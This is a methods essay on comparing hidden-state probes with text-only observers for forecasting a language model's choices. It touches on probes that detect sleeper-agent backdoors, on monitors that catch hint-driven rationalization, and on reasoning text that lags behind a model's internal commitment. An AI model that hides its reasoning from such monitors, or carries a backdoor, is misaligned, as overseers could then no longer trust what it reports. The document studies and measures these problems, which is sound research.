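# Comparing white-box probes with black-box predictors of a language model's decisions

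## What is compared, and what a win for the probe can mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People increasingly let such models make choices, such as which answer to give, which tool to call, or whether to go along with a request. A researcher can try to forecast a choice before the model makes it with either a white-box method, which reads the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt, or a black-box method, which uses only the text and the model's outputs. White-box methods need access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and a predictor built this way usually works only for that model. So when a study reports that internal readings predicted a model's choices, it matters a good deal whether a black-box method would have predicted them just as well.

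### From tokens to a forecast

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer adds something to the vector at every position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

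h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ), where h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}).

The attention term (Attn) moves information between token positions. The MLP term, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Another function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

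A language model's choice appears as one or more tokens. The target model is the model that makes the choice, and the target decision, Y, is the recorded choice that both forecasting methods are used to predict. The cut-off is the last token that either method may use.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the target model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and records the decision that followed. The researcher then fits a small classifier to these pairs. For a yes-or-no decision, a linear probe has the form

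p = σ(w·h + b),

where w holds one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the target model untouched. The researcher scores the probe on prompts kept out of training, often by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5.

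An observer is any predictor that does not read the target model's hidden states. It can be a fixed rule (such as always predicting the first option listed), a classifier based on word counts, or a second language model that reads the prompt and predicts the answer. Some observers query the target model, sampling several answers or reading the probabilities it assigns to them. They still count as black-box because they use only its outputs. A predictor's access regime is what it may see, query and train on.

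The comparator is the observer, or simpler predictor, against which the researcher scores the probe. With S for the score on a common metric and a common set of cases, the probe advantage is

Δ = S(probe) − S(comparator).

### Five claims that a winning probe is used to support

The weakest claim is that the decision is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from hidden states better than chance, with a held-out AUROC reliably above 0.5. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes linear probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The probes distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But in the survey's example, the trigger is the year 2024 instead of 2023, which a text filter could also detect, so the score alone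 does not show whether the probe offered anything beyond the text.

The researcher needs a comparator for that, and the claim becomes that the probe beats a named observer. The evidence for this claim is a positive Δ under a stated access regime, but Δ may not be positive. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, trained a probe to identify the route that a language model had not taken in a small symbolic world. In a preregistered test on sealed data, the probe scored 0.020 on the study's paired accuracy measure, against 0.195 for a baseline that used the text and the model's observed choice. A positive Δ supports a claim only about the observer tested, because the probe might not beat a different one.

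A claim of incremental value concerns what hidden states add to the best black-box features, and subtracting one score from another can miss it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate this with parts of speech. Suppose a hidden state encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on that state would lose to a simple table of words, since most words are unambiguous, and yet the state would hold just what the table lacks. Their remedy is to train one predictor on the baseline features B together with the hidden state H, and another on B with zeros in place of H:

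gain = S([B; H]) − S([B; 0]).

The upper layer of ELMo, an early language model, had 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors when measured by plain subtraction, and 0.20 when measured by this method. Likewise, a probe that does worse than a good observer overall may still correctly predict some decisions that the observer gets wrong. If a probe beats a word counter, hidden states improve on word counts, but they may not improve on a stronger black-box predictor.

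Privileged information is predictive information that a stated class of observers cannot recover from what they are given. A claim that information is privileged covers every observer in the class, so no single comparison can establish it. To support the claim, the probe must predict better than each of several strong observers from the class, developed with comparable data and effort. For example, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe on a model's own states with probes on other models' states.

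That the model uses the decoded information is a causal claim, and prediction scores cannot carry it. A layer can hold leftovers that no later layer reads. Barez and colleagues describe two interventions that bear on the matter. Amnesic probing removes the probe's direction w from the hidden state,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the removed information contributed, provided that the removal did not damage other information. No change is weak evidence of the opposite, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching copies the component that the probe reads from one run into another and checks whether the output moves with it.

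A probe's advantage over black-box predictors doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A probe could beat every available black-box predictor by reading a by-product of the computation, or tie with a simple one while reading the quantity that drives the choice. Someone who wants a warning before a bad decision doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information. For them, the most important result is how much adding the probe improves on black-box prediction alone.

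### Why an unlimited observer gains nothing from hidden states

Let X be the complete token sequence up to the cut-off and H a hidden state that the target model computes from it. With the weights fixed, X determines H: the same text gives the same vector, apart from small numerical variation in the hardware. The conditional mutual information I(Y; H | X) measures how much H reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has X. Since X leaves no uncertainty about H, there is nothing for H to contribute:

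I(Y; H | X) = 0, and so I(Y; X, H) = I(Y; X).

Random sampling does not change this. Tokens sampled before the cut-off are part of X, and later random draws are in neither X nor H.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for grammatical labels and BERT, an earlier language model. They added that if no two sentences ever share the same vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the two contain exactly the same information about any label. They concluded that looking for syntax in the vectors makes no sense if the goal is information in this strict sense. Comparing probes with observers requires only the weaker half of the result, that H cannot exceed X. A single hidden state may well contain less information than the input. Sion applies the point to studies of model choices, where the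 useful question is how information already in the input comes to be represented and used.

An observer with the weights and enough computing power can run the target model on X, obtain H, and compute the answer, so no probe can beat it. A claim that a probe has privileged information over all possible observers is therefore false. The claim is meaningful only for a class of observers with stated limits.

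The argument also requires the observer to see the complete input. If the observer sees only a part Z, such as the user's message without the developer's hidden instructions, then I(Y; H | Z) can be positive. This quantity is the most that an otherwise unlimited observer could gain, in log score, from an internal readout. A probe that wins under these conditions may win because the observer did not see the withheld text.

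### Usable information

Shannon's measure of information does not account for real observers' limited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the example of an intercepted encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, the ciphertext contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plaintext, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a realistic reader can learn almost nothing from it.

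Their alternative fixes a predictive family V, the set of prediction functions that a given predictor may use. Let U stand for uncertainty. The uncertainty that remains about Y for someone who reads X with functions from V is the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves:

U_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ].

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing no input at all:

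I_V(X → Y) = U_V(Y | ∅) − U_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, I_V(X → Y) equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is restricted, processing X can increase it. For example, if X is encrypted and t decrypts it, I_V(t(X) → Y) can be large while I_V(X → Y) is close to zero. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features, which add no information but can make existing information easier to use. A language model's layers can likewise turn a prompt from which its decision is hard to predict into a vector from which it is easy to predict.

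The definition also shows what Δ measures. Score both predictors by log loss in bits, let the probe draw on a family V and the observer on a family W, and suppose both have ample data. Then

Δ = I_V(H → Y) − I_W(X → Y).

The terms differ in both input and family, so a positive Δ can mean that the target model has processed the text in a useful way, or only that V is a more powerful family than W. If W is rich enough to contain the target model's computation followed by the probe, Δ cannot be positive. This is the earlier deterministic-function argument, with the observer's power made explicit in the formula. Because Δ is an average, it can also hide variation between cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding measure for a single prompt can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better to ignore its input.

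Usable information assumes that someone has already found the best function in the family, so it does not account for limited data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead measure what a learner can extract after a given number of examples. Under this measure, processing the input can help and additional input can hurt. With very few examples, the learners in their experiments overfitted the long BERT vectors and did worse than a simple distribution over the labels. Similarly, in earlier experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, BERT's vectors yielded 0.13 bits less about Turkish parts of speech than a plain table of word vectors. Theory rules out a true deficit, and they attributed the shortfall to the finite training set. A shortage of labels can therefore produce a spurious loss for the probe as well as a spurious win, depending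 on how many examples each method needs.

The observer may also lack the weights, and unlimited computation would not remove this limit. H depends on both the text and the weights, so an observer who doesn't know the weights can't determine H from the text alone. Seeing H would give them information about how this particular model processes this prompt. Without it, they must learn how the model tends to decide from examples of its past decisions. In the sleeper-agent case, a text classifier fitted to prompts without the trigger could not have learned that the year mattered, although the weights already encoded this.

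### Control tasks

The definition of usable information does not specify how powerful the probe should be. A large enough classifier might learn the decision rule from its training labels and use the hidden state only as a copy of the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. For part-of-speech tagging, they built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can do well on the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

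On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have memorised nearly all of them.

Recent studies design the control to test for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe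 can separate successes from failures within a position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because favouring high selectivity means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language. They prefer the most accurate probe, since in information-theoretic terms learning a task and reading it off the representation are the same. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a random-tag task, which would make it the least selective method in the study, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite.

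The disagreement depends on what the probe is for. If the goal is only accurate prediction, the objection by Pimentel and colleagues is persuasive, and a strong probe is fine. But if Δ is meant to show something about hidden states, a probe that can memorise more than the observer has an advantage that does not come from its input. Running the same control task on both would reveal this difference in their ability to memorise.

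### A worked case

Suppose each prompt contains two independent readings, each equally likely to be 3 or −3. The target model accepts when their product is positive and rejects when it is negative. The surrounding wording varies but doesn't affect the decision. The model accepts half the prompts, so a predictor starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision.

A linear classifier on word counts sees zero, one or two minus signs. The model accepts at zero and at two and rejects at one. The classifier's score can only rise or fall steadily with the count, so it always places one group of acceptances above the rejections and the other group below them. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5. (A fixed threshold could still get three prompts in four right, by giving up on one group of acceptances, so accuracy would paint a kinder picture.)

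Suppose that by some late layer the target model has multiplied the two readings, and that one direction in the hidden state carries the sign of the product. A linear probe then recovers the sign perfectly, and so does an observer that takes the two numbers from the text and multiplies them.

| Predictor | AUROC | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts | 0.5 | 0 |
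| Linear probe, late layer | 1.0 | 1 |
| Observer that multiplies the two numbers | 1.0 | 1 |
| Linear probe, early layer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probe with its own hidden layer, early layer | 1.0 | 1 |

The late-layer probe has an advantage of 0.5 over the word counter and none over the multiplying observer. Its hidden states add a full bit of information to the word counts but nothing to the product, so they contain no privileged information relative to observers that can multiply. It is still unclear whether the model uses the probe's direction, since it might compute the product twice and base its decision on the other copy. Removing the direction would be a first step toward finding out.

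The early-layer rows assume that the hidden state there encodes the sign of each reading separately, but not yet their product. A linear probe then fails for the same reason as the word counter. A probe with a hidden layer succeeds because it does the multiplication, and the same small network would succeed if given the two numbers directly from the text. A linear probe can also fail even when the hidden state contains the information. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on division in modular arithmetic. The model answered about 95% of held-out problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20% right. Ordinary language models end in a linear map, so the next token's scores can be read linearly from the last layer, but this is not guaranteed for earlier layers or for decisions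 several tokens away.

In a more realistic case, the target model gives the wrong answer on one prompt in ten, evenly across acceptances and rejections, for reasons that depend on the wording. The observer that multiplies correctly then predicts the model's actual choices with an AUROC of 0.90. A probe on a direction that tracks the actual choice, errors included, stays at 1.0. The remaining advantage of 0.10 comes entirely from the prompts this model gets wrong, and an observer could eliminate it by learning which wordings cause the errors or by running a copy of the model.

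## Fixing the decision and the moment of prediction

In the worked case above, each prompt led straight to a decision, so every predictor had the same text as input. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer, which can put thousands of tokens between the prompt and the choice. A researcher can read a hidden state at any of these tokens. If the probe uses one from late in the reasoning and the observer gets only the prompt, Δ mixes the value of hidden states with the value of the extra text. To separate the two, the researcher has to fix the target decision and the cut-off, meaning the last token either predictor may use, before fitting either predictor.

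### A decision that a program can score

Each finished run needs a label that a program can assign by a fixed rule. Tool use is the simplest case. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether a reasoning model called a tool or replied without one.

Multiple-choice answers need more care because a probe can learn to predict the option letter instead of the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) prevented this by shuffling which of two options stood under A and which under B, then converting each chosen letter back to its meaning, such as "plausible" or "implausible". Researchers also need to decide in advance how to handle outputs that match no option, because invalid outputs are rarely random. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a study of value judgements in 35 model configurations,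 treated unparsable outputs as missing and reported how many there were. Eighteen configurations lacked usable data for comparing ratings with later choices.

Some studies use the same methods to predict something other than a choice. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) predicted whether a model's answer to a maths problem would be correct. Correctness depends on the answer key as well as on the model, and a predictor can do well just by recognising hard problems. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) predicted what kind of event would come next in a story the model was writing. Another language model picked out and labelled the events, so the labels needed checking. In a sample of 30 stories, a majority of three human annotators accepted 91.9% of the events.

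The label and the hidden states should also come from the same run, because a model sampled with some randomness can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Cox and colleagues sampled outputs this way. Chetvergov and colleagues avoided any mismatch by saving the hidden states during the pass that produced the answer.

### One cut-off for both predictors

Write a run as tokens x₁, …, xₙ, let c be the cut-off, and let the decision come after token c. The hidden state h at layer ℓ and position c depends on x₁, …, x_c and on nothing later. The observer should therefore receive the text of x₁, …, x_c, and the probe advantage becomes a function of the cut-off:

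Δ(c) = S(probe on h_{ℓ,c}) − S(observer on x₁, …, x_c).

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the target model to the end and save its tokens and its decision.
2. Choose c by a rule that uses only the text so far, such as "the last prompt token" or "100 tokens into the reasoning".
3. Read the hidden state at c.
4. Convert tokens 1 to c back into text and give the observer that string.
5. Score both predictors on the same held-out runs, then repeat for other values of c.

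A value of Δ measured at one cut-off may not hold elsewhere in the run. Measuring Δ at several cut-offs lets the researcher see whether and when the observer catches up as text accumulates.

Step 4 is easy to get slightly wrong because tokens don't always line up with sentences. One token can contain a full stop and the start of whatever follows. Jung and colleagues handled this unusually precisely. They saved the hidden state after the model had processed the token that completed a sentence's last character, and cut the observer's text at the character where that token's visible text ended. If the token also included some of the following story, they dropped the position rather than substituting a neighbouring one. This rule excluded no positions from the final data.

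Researchers can also collect hidden states by passing the finished text through the target model once and selecting the positions they want, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did. This is valid for models in which each position attends only to earlier ones. If the observer is built on a bidirectional model such as BERT, researchers must truncate the text at the moment of prediction before encoding it, because the vector for an early word would otherwise reflect the words after it.

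### A tool call with four cut-offs

Esakkiraja and colleagues show a run in which a user asks Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, to play a children's song. The only available tool sets the volume, and the model doesn't call it. The timeline marks four possible cut-offs in this run.

```
  Request for a song; one tool, which sets the volume
● PROMPT END
  Reasoning: the tool does not play music
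● EARLY REASONING
  Reasoning: so tell the user that playing it is not possible
● REASONING END
  First token of the reply
● REPLY BEGUN
  Rest of the reply, with no tool call
```

The table shows what each pairing of probe and observer would be worth.

| Probe reads at | Observer's text ends at prompt end | Observer's text ends at early reasoning | Observer's text ends at reasoning end | Observer's text ends at reply begun |
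|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt end | Comparable | Observer ahead | Observer ahead | Observer has the decision |
| Early reasoning | Probe ahead | Comparable | Observer ahead | Observer has the decision |
| Reasoning end | Probe ahead | Probe ahead | Comparable, but the text states the answer | Observer has the decision |
| Reply begun | Probe has the decision | Probe has the decision | Probe has the decision | Nothing left to forecast |

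Any win by a probe that has seen more text than the observer could be explained by the extra text. If the observer has seen more, a probe win is more convincing, but a loss may only reflect the text the probe lacked. Both predictors should do very well at the end of the reasoning, so a tie there is uninformative. The first token of the reply usually reveals the decision, since a tool call tends to open with its own marker.

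Esakkiraja and colleagues applied their main probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. They trained logistic probes for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two tool-use benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). At this point, the probe on the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then returned almost to 1 by the end. The probe's predictions at the end of the prompt matched those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

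They also tested whether this early state influences the decision. They took the average difference between hidden states before tool calls and before other replies, and added or subtracted it as the model ran. At the strongest setting, this changed the decision in 11% to 79% of held-out cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

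The study reports no baseline that predicts the decision from the text alone, so these scores show only that the decision can be decoded early. The text may be enough to predict some decisions. Anyone who reads the song request alongside the tool's description can guess that no call will follow. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, which a one-line rule could detect. In the BFCL set, cases with a suitable tool come from one collection and cases without one come from another, so a text classifier might separate many of them by style alone. The missing baseline is a text classifier, or another language model, that receives the request and the tool definitions up to the same token and predicts this model's call.

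### Before the output is not before the answer

A hidden state at the end of the prompt has already passed through the target model's layers, and on an easy question that computation may be enough to produce the answer. "Before the output" therefore means only before any output text, and the model may already have computed its answer by then.

Cox and colleagues looked for answers that models settle on this early. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks with two possible answers each, using 500 training and 500 test questions per task. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the hidden state at the colon. The probe's direction was the average state before one answer minus the average state before the other.

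| Task | AUROC across the five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4%, 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8%, 88.6% |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8%, 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4%, 89.6% |

The probe did best on tasks where reasoning added little, which fits the idea that the model had its answer before it reasoned. Cox and colleagues found further evidence for this when they took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases.

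An early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. Steering the hidden states along the probe's direction also often flipped answers, and it was more effective than equally large pushes in random directions. Large random pushes flipped answers too, with the flip rate levelling off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

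The main results include no text observer, but the accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of its performance. An observer that always answers the question correctly would match Gemma 2 9B's choices on logical deduction 89.6% of the time. If the model's mistakes are split evenly between the two answers, the observer's AUROC would be about 0.90, compared with 0.878 for the probe. By the same arithmetic, this observer would score higher than the probe on logical deduction for three of the five models, and lower on every other task. A real observer would make some mistakes, but it could also learn patterns in the model's choices from the 500 training questions.

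Cox and colleagues had nearly completed an easier comparison. They asked each model for a direct answer without reasoning, and used the responses to measure accuracy. Scoring those answers as forecasts of the answers given after reasoning would provide a black-box observer that has exactly the same cut-off as the probe. The ellipsis test result is weak evidence that this observer would do well, at least on the questions that models get right.

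### When the reasoning already states the answer

The longer a model reasons, the more likely it is to have stated its decision in the text. Once it has, a probe may predict the decision only because the hidden state encodes those words. A matched observer would reveal this, because its score would rise to match the probe's. Without that comparison, the probe's rising score can be mistaken for success. This makes it hard to interpret the near-perfect AUROC that Esakkiraja and colleagues found at the end of reasoning.

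A direct check is to find the token where each run's text first commits to an answer, and to score earlier cut-offs separately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, came close to this design. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which asks for graduate-level science. At each point in the reasoning they compared three forecasts of the final answer:

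- a probe that pools the hidden states of the tokens up to that point;
- forced answering, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the target model choose an option at once;
- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the question and the reasoning so far and reports the answer that the model has committed to, or "N/A" if there is none yet.

The probe, forced answering and the monitor all use the same stretch of reasoning, so this study did match its observers in time. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, well before the monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a "performativity" score, the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.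 For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. The score identifies the tasks on which the text lags behind the hidden states, but it compares slopes, so it isn't a probe advantage in the sense of Δ.

How much we can infer about hidden states from the MMLU-Redux gap depends on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues let the monitor answer "N/A" to discourage it from working out the answer itself. It therefore measures when the text reveals a commitment, which is useful for dating leakage, but it is weak at forecasting the model's eventual choice. An observer that answered the recall question from its own knowledge would often match DeepSeek-R1 from the first token. Forced answering matters more here because it is a black-box method, and on MMLU-Redux it too was far ahead of the monitor early on. The study lacks a text observer trained, or at least instructed, to forecast the final answer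 at every cut-off.

### When the probe reads a later token

The cut-offs can also differ by accident. For instance, a researcher might compare an observer that reads only the prompt with a probe trained on hidden states averaged over the whole response, including the tokens that express the decision.

Chetvergov and colleagues estimate how much this can matter. They took each model's hidden states at the last prompt token and, separately, the average of its hidden states over the output. They used each to predict which of two responses to a dilemma the model would choose, and which it would choose when one was its own earlier answer. The figures are medians for instruction-tuned configurations, and 0.5 is chance.

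| Choice | Balanced accuracy at the last prompt token | Balanced accuracy averaged over the output |
|---|---|---|
| Between two written responses | 0.725 | 0.772 |
| Between its own answer and a written response | 0.500 | 0.635 |

For choices that involve the model's own answer, the median probe performed at chance before the output and clearly above chance afterwards. Someone who compared the later probe with an observer that saw only the prompt could mistake this gain for an advantage of hidden states. Chetvergov and colleagues correctly conclude that only the reading at the last prompt token supports a claim about the time before the decision. Their probe results include no comparison with a text observer at either position.

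The later scores are also well below 1, although the output contains the choice. This may be partly because the study reduced each state to 256 numbers before fitting the probe. A leak doesn't always produce a near-perfect score, and the dependable test is to move the probe back to the observer's cut-off and check whether its advantage remains.

A matched cut-off can still disadvantage the probe if the probe reads only one token there. The last prompt token is much the same in every run, while the token 5% of the way into the reasoning can vary widely. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at predicting answers during reasoning, whereas their pooling probe succeeded. This casts some doubt on the early dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues observed with single-token probes. The dip may occur because reasoning introduces uncertainty, as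 they suggest, or because the token is a poor place to read the decision. Letting the probe pool earlier states would help separate these explanations. A text observer keeps the whole prompt at every cut-off, so its score need not dip in the same place. Δ could therefore fall during the reasoning simply because of where the probe reads.

### Boundaries drawn with hindsight

Many studies choose cut-offs that depend on the finished text, such as the point five per cent of the way through the reasoning, which can't be located until the reasoning ends. That point may be 10 tokens into one run and 100 into another. If both predictors use the same positions, this doesn't by itself favour either, but a live monitor could not reproduce the test. The comparison becomes unfair when only one predictor also receives the cut-off positions, or features built from them, as input.

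Jung and colleagues faced this problem with stories. Four open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. An annotating model read each complete story, marked the main events and labelled each event as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. An event could have more than one label. At the end of an event, a probe predicted the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. Two main observers used the story's text up to exactly the same point. Both used embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from text. One embedded the whole story so far, and the other split it at the ends of past events and averaged the embeddings of the pieces.

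The annotator that made the cuts had read the ending, so the observer that used them had some help from hindsight. The help was probably small, because averaging the pieces beat embedding the whole text for two models and lost to it for the other two. It could only have made the observer stronger, so it can't explain a probe win. All the predictors also benefited from working at true event ends, which a system reading along with the story would have to guess.

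Jung and colleagues scored the predictors by average precision, which is high when a predictor ranks events that carry a label above those that don't. A predictor that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the label's frequency. The table shows the probe's lead over that baseline and over the better of the two main observers.

| Model | Next event: lead over label frequency | Next event: lead over better text observer | Fourth event ahead: lead over label frequency | Fourth event ahead: lead over better text observer |
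|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.026 |
| Qwen | 0.213 | 0.041 | 0.102 | −0.017 |
| Gemma | 0.282 | 0.081 | 0.160 | −0.022 |
| Mistral | 0.190 | 0.081 | 0.075 | −0.019 |

In every model, hidden states predicted event types above the baseline for at least the next four events, but they significantly beat both of the main text observers only for the next event. If the study had compared them only with the baseline, as several others do, it would have reported that a probe could predict four or more events ahead. The text observers' results show that most of the predictive information was available from the story itself.

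This comparison is the most carefully time-matched of those here. A plausible interpretation is that a story's characters and unresolved conflicts constrain what may happen later, and text embeddings capture these constraints about as well as hidden states do. What happens immediately next may be easier to read from the model's hidden states than from these embeddings. The comparison is limited because Jung and colleagues tried only simple linear readouts of text features, and they say that stronger text predictors remain to be tested.

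### When late cut-offs keep only long cases

A cut-off 400 tokens into the reasoning excludes every run that finished earlier. The remaining runs are longer and usually harder, so scores can rise or fall from one cut-off to the next because the set of cases changed.

David traced a decline of this kind. The study used 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, and two models of 8 billion parameters, one of them the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Probes read the hidden states after 4 to 512 tokens of reasoning. Their AUROC for predicting eventual correctness was 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred, and then declined. Many problems had dropped out by then, with 1,500 cases at the first cut-off and only 566 at the last. The probes' accuracy was nearly constant within the easy group and within the hard group, so the overall decline came from the changing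 mix of problems and not from a loss of information in the hidden states.

The last cut-off, at 512 tokens of reasoning, has a further problem. Both models could write at most 512 tokens, so any answer from a run that reached this cut-off was already in the text, and the probe had nothing left to predict.

The same split by difficulty also weakens the early result. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, compared with 0.84 for all problems together, so part of the overall score comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's difficulty group would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. David compared the probe with the length of the reasoning so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token, which together scored at most 0.59, but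 did not test an observer that read the problem. Given the problem and the same few tokens of reasoning, such an observer could estimate the difficulty and might close much of the gap with the probe.

Predicting further ahead also leaves fewer test cases. For OLMo, Jung and colleagues had 825 test positions from 100 stories when predicting the next event, but only 23 positions from 12 stories when predicting the eleventh event ahead, which requires a story with at least twelve events. They therefore don't conclude from their curves that foresight has a sharp limit.

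The usual remedy is to choose runs long enough to reach every cut-off and score the same runs at each one. David used a version of this method with long chains of up to 256 tokens, and the early AUROC stayed above 0.84. The result then applies only to long runs. Setting cut-offs at percentages of the reasoning keeps every run in the sample, but the same percentage can cover very different amounts of text, and it can be located only after the reasoning ends. With either method, researchers should report the number of runs and the share of each decision beside every value of Δ(c), so that readers can tell a change in the predictors from a change in the cases.

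## Giving both predictors the same information

With a shared cut-off, neither predictor can use text from later in the run than the other, but they may still have different information. The observer may lack a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the target model received, or the probe may have been trained on thousands of the model's past decisions while the observer was given none. Researchers can show these differences in an access table, with a row for each source of information and a column for each predictor. They should fill it in before running anything, because after seeing the results they may be tempted to call an input unfair only if it helped the predictor they hoped would lose.

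### An access table for a hinted question

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that an expert thinks the answer is B. The target model reasons and then answers B. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to detect when such a hint had changed a model's answer. They ran three open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions from four benchmarks, with and without a hint, and without random sampling. They called a run "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it chose that option even without the hint. Predicting the hint's effect on the choice is slightly different from predicting the choice itself.

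Their main comparison used only motivated and aligned runs. They trained one probe on hidden states from just before the reasoning and another on those from the last token of the reasoning. The observer was GPT-5-nano, a small language model prompted to judge each run without labelled examples. In the table, "hidden state" means the predictor gets the item only through the hidden state it reads.

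| Item | Probe before reasoning | Probe after reasoning | GPT-5-nano monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, if any | Hidden state | Hidden state | Text |
| User prompt with hint | Hidden state | Hidden state | Text, plus a note explaining the hint |
| Tool results | None in this task | None in this task | None in this task |
| Reasoning text | No | Hidden state | Text |
| Final answer | No | No | Text |
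| Output probabilities | Next token only, through the hidden state | Next token only, through the hidden state | No |
| Repeated samples | No | No | No |
| Past decisions of the same model | Yes, in the labels | Yes, in the labels | No |
| Labelled training cases | From up to 2,560 questions per dataset | From up to 2,560 questions per dataset | None |
| Permission to query the model | No | No | No |

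The early probe and the monitor had comparable AUROCs. The monitor was given the reasoning and the answer, while the probe was trained on labels, so the tie is weak evidence about either hidden states or text. The final answer probably gave the monitor little help, because every run in this comparison ended in the hinted option. But when the early probe is applied, before the reasoning, it isn't yet known which runs will end that way. When Mirtaheri and Belkin also included runs in which the model resisted the hint, the early probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. They had no observer for this version, although they could have trained a classifier on the text of the hinted questions.

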